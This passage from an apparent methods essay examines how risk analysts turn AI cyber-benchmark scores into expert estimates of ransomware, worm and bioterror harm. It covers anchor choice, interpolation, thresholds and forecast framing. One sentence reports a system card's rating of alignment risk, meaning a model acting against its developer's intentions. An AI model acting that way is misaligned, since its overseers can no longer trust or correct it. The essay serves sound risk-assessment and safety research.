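These choices affect the study's comparison between human and simulated experts. With current AI, the human panel's answers implied a much larger increase in total damage, but the two results describe different states. On Cybench, the human experts' state was weaker, so giving both panels the same task would probably widen the gap. On BountyBench, the human panel's published state, librechat, is slightly harder than paddle, so matching the tasks would have the opposite effect. The comparison at the highest capability level avoids this problem because both panels gave estimates for the same two tasks, Randsubware and pytorch.

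The number of attempts also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench tasks when Anthropic gave it ten attempts at each. The same procedure converts this to about 28 tasks out of 42, which assigns the model to task 24 for the human panel and task 26 for the simulated experts. An attacker who can easily check whether an attempt has worked may care more about the ten-attempt result. But the experts' question required a model to solve the task reliably, and a model that needs ten attempts does not.

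Counting untested tasks as failures can keep a newer model out of the top state even if it solves every task it attempts. On a 35-task selection from Cybench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% with a single attempt per task, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. The procedure would convert Opus 4.6's score to 35 out of 42 and place the model at task 35, below the top anchor, Randsubware, at 38. Using the unadjusted percentage would put it in the top state. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* also lists Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 100% on Cybench, so it would get the same state as Opus 4.6.

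### How much rounding down lowers the estimate

Rounding down is the less cautious choice when estimating harm, even though it avoids crediting a model with abilities it hasn't shown. If harm rises with capability, the estimate will be too low for every model between two anchors, except where experts gave a lower estimate for a harder task, as the simulated experts sometimes did.

Rounding down to the nearest anchor can lower the estimate by almost the full difference between neighbouring anchors. In the pilot, the average estimated chance of success at the malware step was 35.4% for a model whose hardest task has an FST of 123 minutes, and 48.2% at 244 minutes. A model that could solve tasks of up to 240 minutes would be rounded down to the 123-minute anchor and assigned 35.4%, nearly 13 percentage points below the estimate at 244 minutes. If models were spread evenly between those anchors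 and the true probability rose in a straight line, rounding down would lower the estimate by 6.4 percentage points on average.

Assigning scores to anchors also makes progress look sudden. On the human panel's Cybench anchors, a model could go from task 11 to task 23 without any change in estimated risk. Solving one more task would move it to the next anchor, Partial Tenacity, and change all five Cybench factors at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closer to Partial Tenacity than its assignment suggests. It would have reached task 23 if Murray and colleagues had applied its 55% score to all 42 tasks.

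Assigning a model to the wrong state matters little where the estimates hardly change between states. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the simulated experts' most likely value for the ransom was about $627,000 with current AI and $625,000 at the top anchors. But their most likely value for the number of criminal groups rose from 12 to 18, and the chance that a whole attack succeeds rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. The most likely value for total annual damage rose from about $103 million to $196 million, so a mistake of several states could change that estimate a good deal.

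More anchors would shrink the rounding error, but each adds questions for the experts. Rounding to the nearest anchor would remove the consistent downward bias, though not the jumps.

### Spreading weight over neighbouring states

In a Bayesian network, the analyst can assign probabilities to several states of the capability variable instead of choosing one. Murray and colleagues note that this distribution can reflect either the analyst's uncertainty about what a model can do or attackers' use of several models of different ability. It can also represent a model whose score falls between two anchors.

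Suppose the model's place on the capability axis is s, between a lower anchor at a and an upper anchor at b. The analyst can give the upper state the weight

w = (s − a) / (b − a)

and the lower state the remaining 1 − w. If the experts' average estimates at the two anchors are p(a) and p(b), the network's average is

(1 − w) × p(a) + w × p(b) = p(a) + [(s − a) / (b − a)] × [p(b) − p(a)]

The right-hand side is the formula for a straight line between the two anchors, so spreading weight this way gives the same average for a single risk factor as linear interpolation. For a model at 200 minutes in the pilot, w is (200 − 123) / (244 − 123), or about 0.64. The estimate is then 43.5%, whereas rounding down would give 35.4%.

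On SaferAI's ranked lists, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at task 20 would have a weight of 9/13, or 69%, on the human panel's anchor at task 24 and 31% on the one at task 11. With the simulated experts' anchors, the weights would be 20% on task 24 and 80% on task 19. The BountyBench agent at task 14 would have 85% on librechat and 15% on agentscope, if librechat ranks 16th. So even if the published choice of librechat broke the rounding rule, it probably gave a more sensible estimate than following the rule would have. These weights assume equal spacing between ranks, and measuring the spacing in minutes would give different weights. Other rules for the weights, or a fitted curve, would give a different path between the anchors.

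Weighting the anchors no longer gives the same result as linear interpolation if the analyst interpolates several risk factors separately and then multiplies them. Suppose damage is the product of five factors, all dependent on the same benchmark, and each doubles between two anchors. Damage at the upper anchor is 32 times damage at the lower one. With half the weight on each anchor, average damage is (1 + 32) / 2, or 16.5 times the lower value. Interpolating first gives 1.5 times the lower value for each factor, so damage is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 times the lower value.

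The difference arises because, in the weighted network, a model is either wholly at the lower anchor or wholly at the upper one, for all five factors together. That reasonably describes attackers divided between two models. For a single model of intermediate ability, interpolating each factor seems closer to what the analyst means, since nobody believes such a model has an even chance of being much weaker or much stronger than its score suggests.

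### A single threshold has two states

The simplest capability variable has only two states, below a threshold and at or above it. Many AI companies' safety frameworks work this way: if tests show that a model has reached a specified level of a dangerous capability, then the company must apply specified safeguards. Written as a risk curve, such a rule would be

p(s) = p₀ if s < T, and p₁ if s ≥ T

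where T is the threshold, p₀ the probability of harm below it, and p₁ the probability at or above it. Companies usually set T without estimating p₀ or p₁. Murray and colleagues object that a company then can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient.

Using only two states also rounds scores down most severely, since a model just short of the threshold is treated the same as one far below it. A threshold is still practical because many decisions have only two options, such as releasing a model or holding it back, and a single cut-off is easier to agree on and check than a table of estimates. Even for a decision with two options, an analyst can estimate damage at several anchors and place the threshold where the estimate passes an acceptable limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes research on using Bayesian networks for both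 thresholds and graded tiers of risk, and on revising experts' initial assumptions as real-world observations come in.

Anthropic considers more than one benchmark score when it assesses a model's cyber risk. In 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to the capabilities of its models, had no formal capability threshold for cybersecurity, so Anthropic looked for signs of several dangers, including a large increase in ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events, even though the model had improved greatly on Cybench.

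Under the policy in force in June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes one comparison that resembles a two-state test. It reports that the new model does not go beyond the capabilities of the company's strongest existing models. The cut-off is another group of models, not a fixed score, so it moves as the company's best models improve. The *System Card* also rates the model's alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If "very low" fell below a single threshold, a two-state variable would put all these models in the same state and leave out the increase.

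## How many anchors are needed, and where should they be placed?

Each extra anchor means another question about every risk factor that depends on it. In SaferAI's studies of whole attacks, an answer consists of four numbers, so with f risk factors and k anchors for each, one expert gives

4 × f × k

numbers per round. For the ransomware attack on a smaller firm, with ten factors and five anchors, that makes 50 judgments and 200 numbers, or 400 numbers over two rounds. At the pilot's pace of 15 minutes per task, 50 judgments would take twelve and a half hours, and the pilot's experts gave only a single number each time. Murray and colleagues aim for about five anchors per factor in their methodology, and report that one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

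The number of judgments grows much faster if a factor depends on more than one benchmark. Five anchors on each of two benchmarks make 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, so ten factors would need 250 judgments and 1,000 numbers per round. A third benchmark would raise the 25 combinations to 125. SaferAI avoids this by tying each factor to a single benchmark. For later work, Murray and colleagues suggest a latent factor, an unobserved measure of ability that analysts infer from several benchmark scores. Experts would then answer only five questions per factor, but someone would have to describe the levels of that measure in terms an expert can picture, as a benchmark task already does for benchmark scores.

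SaferAI also saves effort by using the same tasks for every factor tied to a benchmark, so a human expert has to study only ten tasks in all. Choosing the most relevant tasks for each factor would fit the questions better, but an expert might then have to study as many as 50. Simulated experts cost far less to question, and they answered at ten anchors per benchmark instead of five.

SaferAI also asks fewer questions by skipping steps with baselines of at least 85%. AI could add little at any one of them, but several small improvements compound. In the ransomware model, leaving aside whether the victim pays, experts estimated five steps with baselines of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to 10.9%. The baseline for the whole attack is 6.4%, and the difference comes from the steps that the model holds fixed. An AI that made all of those fixed steps certain to succeed would raise the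 number of successful attacks by a factor of about 1.7. AI probably wouldn't come close to that upper limit, but it's too large to ignore.

### Putting the tasks in order

Before choosing anchors, analysts need to rank the tasks by difficulty. Cybench's First Solve Times provide a ranking. For BountyBench, SaferAI merged its four language-model rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each candidate's positions. An invented example with five tasks, numbered from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), shows how it works:

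| Task | By difficulty score | By estimated human time | Removing the easiest | Removing the hardest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |

Sorting by the totals gives A, C, B, D, E. Three of the four rankings treat C as harder than B, but the fourth disagrees so strongly that B ends up ranked as harder. Combining rankings helps to cancel independent errors, but all four rankings here came from a language model, so a misreading of a task could appear in every ranking and remain in the totals.

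As a check, SaferAI asks specialists to rank tasks themselves and compares the results using statistics such as Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Murray and colleagues describe the agreement as high. Still, the finished BountyBench list has two entries about the program MLflow with the same title, one at position 31, which is an anchor, and the other at 45. They may be separate flaws that share a description, but if they are the same flaw, a task's position could be wrong by 14 places, almost a third of the list.

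### Even steps in rank, uneven steps in time

The methodology picks tasks at fixed intervals along the ranked list. It then compares each pick with its neighbours and replaces it if a neighbour would add a skill that the other anchors don't cover. If the set still lacks variety, the search widens to tasks further away.

SaferAI's anchors were unevenly spaced. The human panel's anchors were tasks 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38 of 42 on Cybench, and tasks 3, 16, 31, 42 and 47 of 47 on BountyBench. The simulated experts had the same anchors plus five more per benchmark. On Cybench, the extra anchors cut the widest gap from 13 places to 8. On BountyBench, the widest gap is the 15 places between librechat (16) and mlflow0 (31). None of the extra anchors fell inside it, so doubling the number of anchors left it unchanged. Ten evenly spaced anchors would have been about five places apart.

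Anchors spaced evenly by rank would not be spaced evenly by solving time either. The table shows the distances between the pilot's anchors, using the ranks from SaferAI's later list of 42 Cybench tasks.

| Between the anchors at | Places on the list | Minutes | Doublings of solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 42 minutes | 10 | 35 | 2.6 |
| 42 and 123 minutes | 14 | 81 | 1.6 |
| 123 and 244 minutes | 5 | 121 | 1.0 |
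| 244 and 330 minutes | 1 | 86 | 0.4 |

The two hardest anchors are next to each other on the list but 86 minutes apart, while the anchors at 42 and 123 minutes are 81 minutes apart and have 13 tasks between them.

How much of the benchmark the anchors cover also depends on the capability axis. The pilot's anchors span 73% of the list by rank and 58% of Cybench's range of solving times on a log scale, but only 22% in minutes, because the hardest task took almost 25 hours. An analyst who plans to interpolate in minutes should therefore not assume that anchors chosen by rank are well spread.

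### How far off can a guess between two anchors be?

Suppose that p(s) is monotone, meaning that the probability of harm never falls as capability rises. Then for any capability s between anchors at a and b,

p(a) ≤ p(s) ≤ p(b)

If the analyst guesses the midpoint of the two probabilities, the error is at most half the gap:

|p(s) − [p(a) + p(b)] / 2| ≤ [p(b) − p(a)] / 2

This holds whatever the shape of the curve. The pilot's averages nearly satisfy the assumption, but they fall from 36.0% to 35.4% between the anchors at 42 and 123 minutes, so the table uses their average, 35.7%, for both. It uses the 25% baseline as the lower limit and 100% as the upper limit.

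| Hardest task the model can solve | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Largest error of the midpoint (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 minutes | 25.0% | 27.0% | 1.0 |
| 7 to 42 minutes | 27.0% | 35.7% | 4.4 |
| 42 to 123 minutes | 35.7% | 35.7% | 0 |
| 123 to 244 minutes | 35.7% | 48.2% | 6.3 |
| 244 to 330 minutes | 48.2% | 58.2% | 5.0 |
| Over 330 minutes | 58.2% | 100% | 20.9 |

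The zero arises because a monotone curve through two equal averages must be flat between them. It does not mean that anyone knows the probability exactly.

By far the largest gap lies above the top anchor. Murray and colleagues reasonably left out the hardest Cybench tasks because they were less relevant to malware, but this means only the 100% limit constrains the curve for the strongest models. Adding an anchor there would narrow the possible values more than adding one anywhere else. If no suitable task exists, the organisers could instead ask experts how likely success would be with the best AI they can imagine. An answer of 80% would cut the largest error from 20.9 points to 10.9.

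The bound covers only the error from not asking at more points. The averages at the anchors are also uncertain, because only five experts answered. If we treat them as a random sample, the standard error (the typical error from asking a few people instead of everyone) is 6.3 points at the 244-minute anchor and 8.3 points at the 330-minute anchor. Another anchor between those two could remove at most 5 points of error, so within the range that the pilot covered, adding experts would probably have helped more than adding anchors.

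The same reasoning gives a rough answer to how many anchors a study needs. Suppose the baseline is 25%, the upper limit is 100%, and the anchors happen to fall at evenly spaced probabilities. With n anchors, the midpoint errs by at most

75 / [2(n + 1)]

percentage points. Keeping the error under 10 points takes three anchors, and keeping it under 5 takes seven. Five anchors guarantee 6.25 points. But these figures are the best case, since nobody knows in advance which tasks will produce evenly spaced answers.

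### Choosing the next anchor from earlier answers

Anchors can be chosen one at a time. Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and de Montbrun (2023), in *Adaptive approximation of monotone functions*, study how to approximate an unknown monotone function while evaluating it at as few points as possible. Between two known points on its graph, the function must stay inside the box that has those points as opposite corners. Their algorithm, GreedyBox, repeatedly evaluates the function halfway across the box with the largest area, until the boxes are small enough to guarantee the requested accuracy.

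Gaillard and colleagues measure error over the whole axis instead of at a single point. By that measure, guessing the midpoint and drawing a straight line both guarantee a total error of at most half the area of the boxes. At a single point, the line can do worse than the midpoint. If the function jumps just after the lower anchor, the line is wrong there by almost the full gap, and the midpoint by half of it.

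Given the pilot's averages, the algorithm would next choose the box above the top anchor, which is the largest whether we measure width in minutes or in places on the list. Which of the boxes between anchors is largest depends on the axis. In minutes, it is the box from 123 to 244, with an area of 12.5 × 121, or about 1,500. By rank, it is the box from 7 to 42 minutes, with an area of 8.7 × 10 = 87, compared with 12.5 × 5 = 62.5 for the box from 123 to 244. Analysts would have to choose an axis before using the method to decide where to ask.

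Asking experts about two widely separated anchors first would also show which risk factors need few further questions. Murray and colleagues report simulated experts' answers for ransomware, in which the most likely ransom was almost the same with the best AI of late 2025 as at the top anchors, while the most likely number of criminal groups rose by about half. If neither quantity ever falls as capability rises, extra anchors between those two levels would add little information about the ransom but more about the number of groups.

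SaferAI fixed all its anchors in advance in both studies, and there are good reasons to do so. GreedyBox assumes exact answers, so splitting a box achieves little once it is no taller than the uncertainty in the experts' estimates. The IDEA protocol requires private estimates before discussion, so organisers who added an anchor after the first round would have to run another round or skip that step. Experts might also guess why the organisers had added a task at that point and adjust their answers. Adding anchors later is much easier with simulated experts, because each query can be run without showing them the earlier ones.

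### Fewer anchors if the shape is known

An analyst who is willing to assume a shape for the curve needs fewer points. A two-parameter logistic curve has the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + βs

The left-hand side is the log-odds of p, and α and β set the curve's position and steepness. Two anchors determine both parameters exactly, so the curve passes through both points even if its shape is wrong. A third anchor can show that the shape is wrong.

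Such a curve, drawn through the pilot's averages at 7 and 330 minutes, predicts 29.9% at 42 minutes, 37.3% at 123 and 49.5% at 244. The experts' averages there were 36.0%, 35.4% and 48.2%. The prediction at 42 minutes is about 6 points too low, and the other two are within 2 points. With five experts, that error is only weak evidence against the curve, but with two anchors nobody would have seen it. A logistic curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling has four parameters, so fitting it uses more of the anchors and leaves fewer to test it.

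Statisticians have a standard answer to where the points should go when each observation is a yes or a no, such as whether a given dose of a drug works. The classical design for estimating α and β together, known as D-optimal, puts half the trials where 17.6% of them succeed and half where 82.4% do. Two considerations pull against each other. A single trial gives the most information about the log-odds when p is 50%, because the information is proportional to p(1 − p). But estimating the steepness requires points that are far apart. For two points at log-odds of −z and z, where p is the probability at the upper one, the best compromise maximises

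z × p(1 − p)

This product is 0 at 50%, peaks at 0.224 at 82.4%, and falls to 0.140 at 95%. Setting its derivative to zero gives z(2p − 1) = 1, which holds at the peak, where z is about 1.54 and p is 82.4%.

An expert asked about an anchor estimates a rate rather than reporting the outcome of a trial, so the variance of the expert's error need not follow p(1 − p). If experts are typically wrong by the same number of percentage points everywhere, the quantity to maximise becomes z × [p(1 − p)]², and the best points move to about 26% and 74%. If they are wrong by the same amount in log-odds, only z matters, and the points should be as far apart as possible. The evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. In the nine-scenario study, disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant as the tasks got harder, but in the pilot it grew from a range of 25.5–28% at the easiest anchor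 to 38–75% at the hardest.

The classical design also fits this problem poorly in other respects. The pilot's baseline is 25%, so a monotone curve never falls to 17.6%. Placing anchors at chosen probabilities requires knowing the curve, which the study is meant to estimate. An experimenter can run many trials at one dose, but an expert asked the same question twice will mostly repeat the same answer. Still, as in the classical design, anchors where the probability is close to its floor or ceiling provide little information about how steeply it rises in between. They do help locate the floor and ceiling.

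### What five anchors can miss

Some members of the human ransomware panel expected sharp jumps rather than smooth curves. For breaking into the firm's network, Murray and colleagues report estimates that stayed flat over the easier BountyBench tasks, jumped, and then flattened again. The experts generally agreed that a model limited to the easier tasks would hardly help an attacker. The later tasks involve exploiting the kind of flaw that could itself let an attacker in, so a model that solved them might bring the probability of success close to 100%. For the step that includes encrypting the firm's data, the estimates stayed flat and then rose sharply. Some experts put the probability near 100% at the harder Cybench tasks, reasoning that an attacker who had got that far would already know the system well. Estimates for getting malicious code to run rose more smoothly.

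Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the estimated probability of breaking in is 62% at librechat, ranked 16th, and 92% at mlflow0, ranked 31st, and that it barely changes below rank 16 or above rank 31. If the curve is monotone, it cannot move far between two anchors with nearly equal estimates, so the anchors determine the flat parts well. But the jump could come at any of the 14 tasks between librechat and mlflow0, or at mlflow0 itself. For a model at rank 20, the probability might be 62% or 92%. The midpoint, 77%, would be wrong by 15 points in either case. A straight line would give 70% and imply a steady rise that none of the experts predicted.

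Five anchors can therefore show that a jump exists without showing which task triggers it. This matters when using the curve to set a safety threshold. A threshold at librechat would come too early if the jump is at task 30, and one just below mlflow0 would come too late if it is at task 17. Each question about the middle of the remaining gap halves the number of possible positions, so four more questions would find the exact task if the answers were consistent. Adaptive placement helps most with jumps like this. Gaillard and colleagues show that a function made up of a few nearly flat pieces needs very few boxes, however abrupt the steps between them. But a jump above the highest anchor would not show up in the answers.

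More anchors do not always give a clearer curve. The panel's discussion of breaking in included the point that gunicorn, the fourth of the five BountyBench anchors, is closer to flaws in web applications than later tasks are, and so might help attackers more. If so, the estimates change partly because the tasks differ in subject, not only in difficulty. Swapping neighbouring tasks for variety makes this more likely, because neighbouring anchors then test different skills. But if all the anchors tested one skill, they would be a poor measure of a model's general ability.

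The results with ten anchors look consistent with this problem. For the ransomware scenario, total estimated risk rose steadily with task difficulty when human experts gave the estimates, using five anchors per benchmark. With simulated experts and ten anchors, it rose and fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have reacted to how relevant each task was to the attack, or that its judgment of difficulty may have been more accurate than the ranking. They also note that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising estimates. Given these possible causes, the drops can't be taken as real decreases in risk. Extra anchors would be useful for comparing tasks of similar difficulty but different subjects, to measure how much the subject alone changes the estimate.

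### Why did estimates rise faster on BountyBench?

Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the human panel's estimates rose more steeply on BountyBench because that benchmark was more relevant to its risk factors or because its anchors covered a wider range of difficulty.

Some evidence supports the idea of uneven coverage. The BountyBench anchors run up to the hardest task on the list, while the Cybench anchors stop at task 38 of 42, even though the study treats a model at that level as having mastered the benchmark. By SaferAI's conversion, the best AI of late 2025 had reached task 14 on BountyBench and task 20 on Cybench, so four of the human panel's five BountyBench anchors described abilities beyond that AI, compared with three on Cybench. But ranks on the two lists are not directly comparable. To compare the slopes properly, analysts would need to place both sets of tasks on one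 scale, such as human solving time, and BountyBench has no measured times.

A more basic difficulty is that the two benchmarks informed different risk factors. BountyBench informed the number of criminal groups and the number of attacks each attempts, which have no natural upper limit. Cybench informed the ransom and the cost of recovery, where the panel saw limits unrelated to AI, such as what a small firm can afford. Murray and colleagues suspect that the size of the ransom has little to do with either benchmark. Even if the two benchmarks had been equally relevant and hard, the estimates tied to BountyBench would probably have risen faster.

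The comparison is slightly fairer for the steps of the attack, since all of them are probabilities. The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values.

| Step | Benchmark | Best AI of late 2025 | AI at the top anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | BountyBench | 66% | 77% |
| Getting malicious code to run | BountyBench | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | BountyBench | 76% | 82% |
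| Spreading through the network | Cybench | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | Cybench | 82% | 84% |
| Getting the victim to pay | Cybench | 34% | 30% |

Both clear increases are on BountyBench, but so is a step that hardly changed. The simulated experts mostly attributed the small changes on Cybench to the steps themselves. They said that divided networks and good backups stop attackers of any skill, and that whether a victim pays depends mainly on the victim. In their view, a different benchmark would not have removed those obstacles.

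A study could separate the effect of the benchmark from that of the risk factor by asking about the same factor on both benchmarks. Half the experts would estimate the chance of breaking in at five Cybench anchors, and the other half at five BountyBench anchors. This avoids the 25 combinations, because no expert has to consider two scores at once, and each expert still answers only five questions. With nine experts, however, the groups would be very small, and the pilot showed that two small groups can give very different estimates. Having every expert answer both sets would avoid this problem but add five questions per expert for each factor.

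## Should experts be shown a hypothetical future score or a current model's result?

After choosing a benchmark result as an anchor, analysts have to tell the experts which AI achieved it. SaferAI's two human studies used an unnamed, hypothetical AI. Analysts could instead name a current model and report its known result, or ask for a forecast that applies if some model reaches the result by a given date. The correct answers to these three questions can differ even when the benchmark result is the same, because each question implies different things about the rest of the world.

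| | Hypothetical AI with the result | Named current model | Result reached by a given date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the attacks | Whatever the question specifies | Now | The forecast year |
| Defences | Usually today's | Today's | Those the expert expects by then |
| Attackers' access | Whatever the question specifies, often full access | Known, but may change | The expert has to forecast it |
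| Other abilities | The expert infers them from the result | The expert can test them or read about them | The expert infers them from the result and from expected progress |

A hypothetical AI can have any level of ability, including levels that no model has reached, but experts have to invent most of its details. This is awkward even at the easy end of the scale. When SaferAI ran its pilot, the best models were already well past the lowest anchor, so experts had to imagine criminals with worse tools than real criminals could get.

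Experts have much more to go on when they are shown a named model's result, though some of that information can mislead them. Halstead and Righetti warn in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) that expert teams with very large computing budgets obtained the hacking results that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos. A moderately skilled criminal might get much less out of the same model. Access to a model can also change suddenly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions a US directive of June 12, 2026, that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An estimate made the week before would have been based on the wrong set of users.

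### "If a model scores X by 2028"

Dated forecasts differ from the other two kinds of question in a less obvious way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group given a model that scores X would succeed 50% of the time against today's defences. AI progress between now and 2028 has a 40% chance of being fast and a 60% chance of being slow. Fast progress helps defenders too, so in 2028 a group with such a model would succeed 35% of the time after fast progress and 45% after slow progress. The chance that any model reaches X by 2028 is 90% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow.

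An expert could then face three questions:

- If today's attackers were given a model that scores X, how often would they succeed? The answer is 50%.
- If attackers in 2028 were given such a model, however AI had progressed, how often would they succeed? The answer is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 45% = 41%.
- If a model has reached X by 2028 and attackers have it, how often will they succeed? Progress has then probably been fast, with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. The answer is 0.86 × 35% + 0.14 × 45%, or about 36%.

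The fall from 50% to 41% comes from the passage of time. The further fall to 36% comes from what the score reveals about the world in which someone achieved it. If w stands for the state of the world and p(s, w) for the probability of harm when attackers have a model of capability s in that world, the last two answers are

supposed intervention: Σ P(w) p(s, w)

conditional forecast: Σ P(w | s) p(s, w)

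The intervention changes the attackers' tools and leaves the probabilities of the different worlds alone. The forecast revises those probabilities first.

If only half the groups in 2028 had access, and the rest succeeded 25% of the time, the conditional forecast would fall again, to about 31%. The forecast could also rise, because "a model scores X" sets only a minimum on capability, and attackers might have a much better model if progress is fast. A capability anchor sets both a minimum and a maximum.

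Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the estimate for the intervention, which shows what difference the model would make, while someone setting a security budget for 2028 needs the conditional forecast. A curve built from one kind of answer can therefore mislead a reader who takes it for the other.

### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel show the difference. Between May 19 and June 10, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about harm in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

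The table gives the median expert's forecasts of the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

The difference in the 2026 row cannot be caused by what AI can do in 2030, and almost half of 2026 had passed when the experts answered. They probably treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already advancing quickly, as they should in a conditional forecast. The 52% difference in 2031 therefore does not isolate the damage that the extra capability would do.

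The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median forecast was 1% by 2050 with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly a fivefold increase, but the forecasts for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, a more than twelvefold increase.

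In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. If they are right, the probability of harm depends on both the capability and when AI reaches it. SaferAI's questions avoid this problem by holding the date fixed, but the resulting curve needs adjusting before anyone applies it to a model released years later.

Experts who forecast harm by a given date also have to allow for government action. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An expert who expects such restrictions could give a low forecast of harm even if they believe the AI would be very dangerous if criminals used it.

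The two scenarios are also hard to use as anchors because they differ in many abilities at once, and no benchmark result marks a halfway point between them.

### A supposed trial result in biology

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from a much narrower supposition, with no named model and no date. He considers attacks by one to five people who intend to start an epidemic, which he defines as one causing more than 10,000 deaths. He supposes that a randomised trial has found that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who can synthesise an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. He also supposes that AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. He does not specify how the AI does this.

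Righetti multiplies six factors: the number of people with the resources, the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share who could also succeed outside one, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. These are the results, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | Annual chance with the supposed results | Expected deaths per year |
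|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's own estimates | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000, rising to 14,000 |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000, rising to 8,000 |

The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters. They read Righetti's analysis before giving their own estimates, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would have been.

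A trial result has an advantage over a benchmark score as an anchor, because nobody has to judge what solving a test question implies about laboratory work. Righetti's model adds the supposed 10 points directly to the share of STEM graduates who could succeed in a laboratory, raising it from 1% to 11%. Intermediate values for this group also follow from arithmetic. If all else stayed the same, a 5-point rise would add half as many capable people and about half as much risk from them.

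The advantage doesn't extend to the rest of the model. The hypothetical trial includes only STEM graduates, but Righetti raises the success rate of biologists with laboratory PhDs from 20% to 40%, and that of everyone else from 0.1% to 1%. He also doubles the share of STEM graduates who would try. These are judgments about what else would be true if the trial had that result, and another analyst could suppose the same result and judge differently.

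### A computer worm and a date that passed

Halstead and Righetti's study of computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, uses a hypothetical result with a specified date. The condition is that a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months of full-time work. An elite exploit is a tool that can remotely take control of more than 10 million systems without any action by the victims. A second condition is that anyone can download the AI and run it without safeguards.

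Halstead and Righetti surveyed 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts in July and August 2025, in partnership with the Forecasting Research Institute. The table gives the median answers for 2026. The baseline probabilities are the conditional probabilities divided by the reported increases.

| | Experts, baseline | Experts, with the supposed result | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with the supposed result |
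|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The date makes these answers hard to interpret. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both years), and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. The question therefore asked them to suppose that AI would do within months what they thought would take at least another four years. An expert who treated this as a forecast would have pictured a world in which AI had advanced much faster than expected and defenders were unprepared, while one who treated it as an intervention would have kept the world of 2025 and added a single tool. The medians could combine answers based on both readings.

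Halstead and Righetti ran a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026, with 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts. By then the date in the condition had arrived, so respondents could only treat the result as imaginary.

After Claude Mythos appeared in 2026, Halstead and Righetti found it difficult to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would meet their hypothetical condition. But Anthropic initially gave the model to about 150 vetted organisations so that they could find and fix flaws, whereas the survey assumed unrestricted release by default. The estimates for 2026 therefore can't be applied without adjustment to a similar model in a later year, after defenders have had this early access.

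Because the AI was hypothetical, the survey could vary access while keeping capability fixed. Respondents also considered a model available only through a company's safeguarded service, and one given to defenders four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. A question about a named model can't separate access from capability so easily, because the model comes with a release policy.

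### Was the virology score still hypothetical?

The 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* combined a benchmark result with a forecast for a specific year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the forecasts were for 2028, and 22 generalist forecasters answered alongside the experts. The median expert forecast that annual epidemic risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI had several abilities, including matching a top-performing team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

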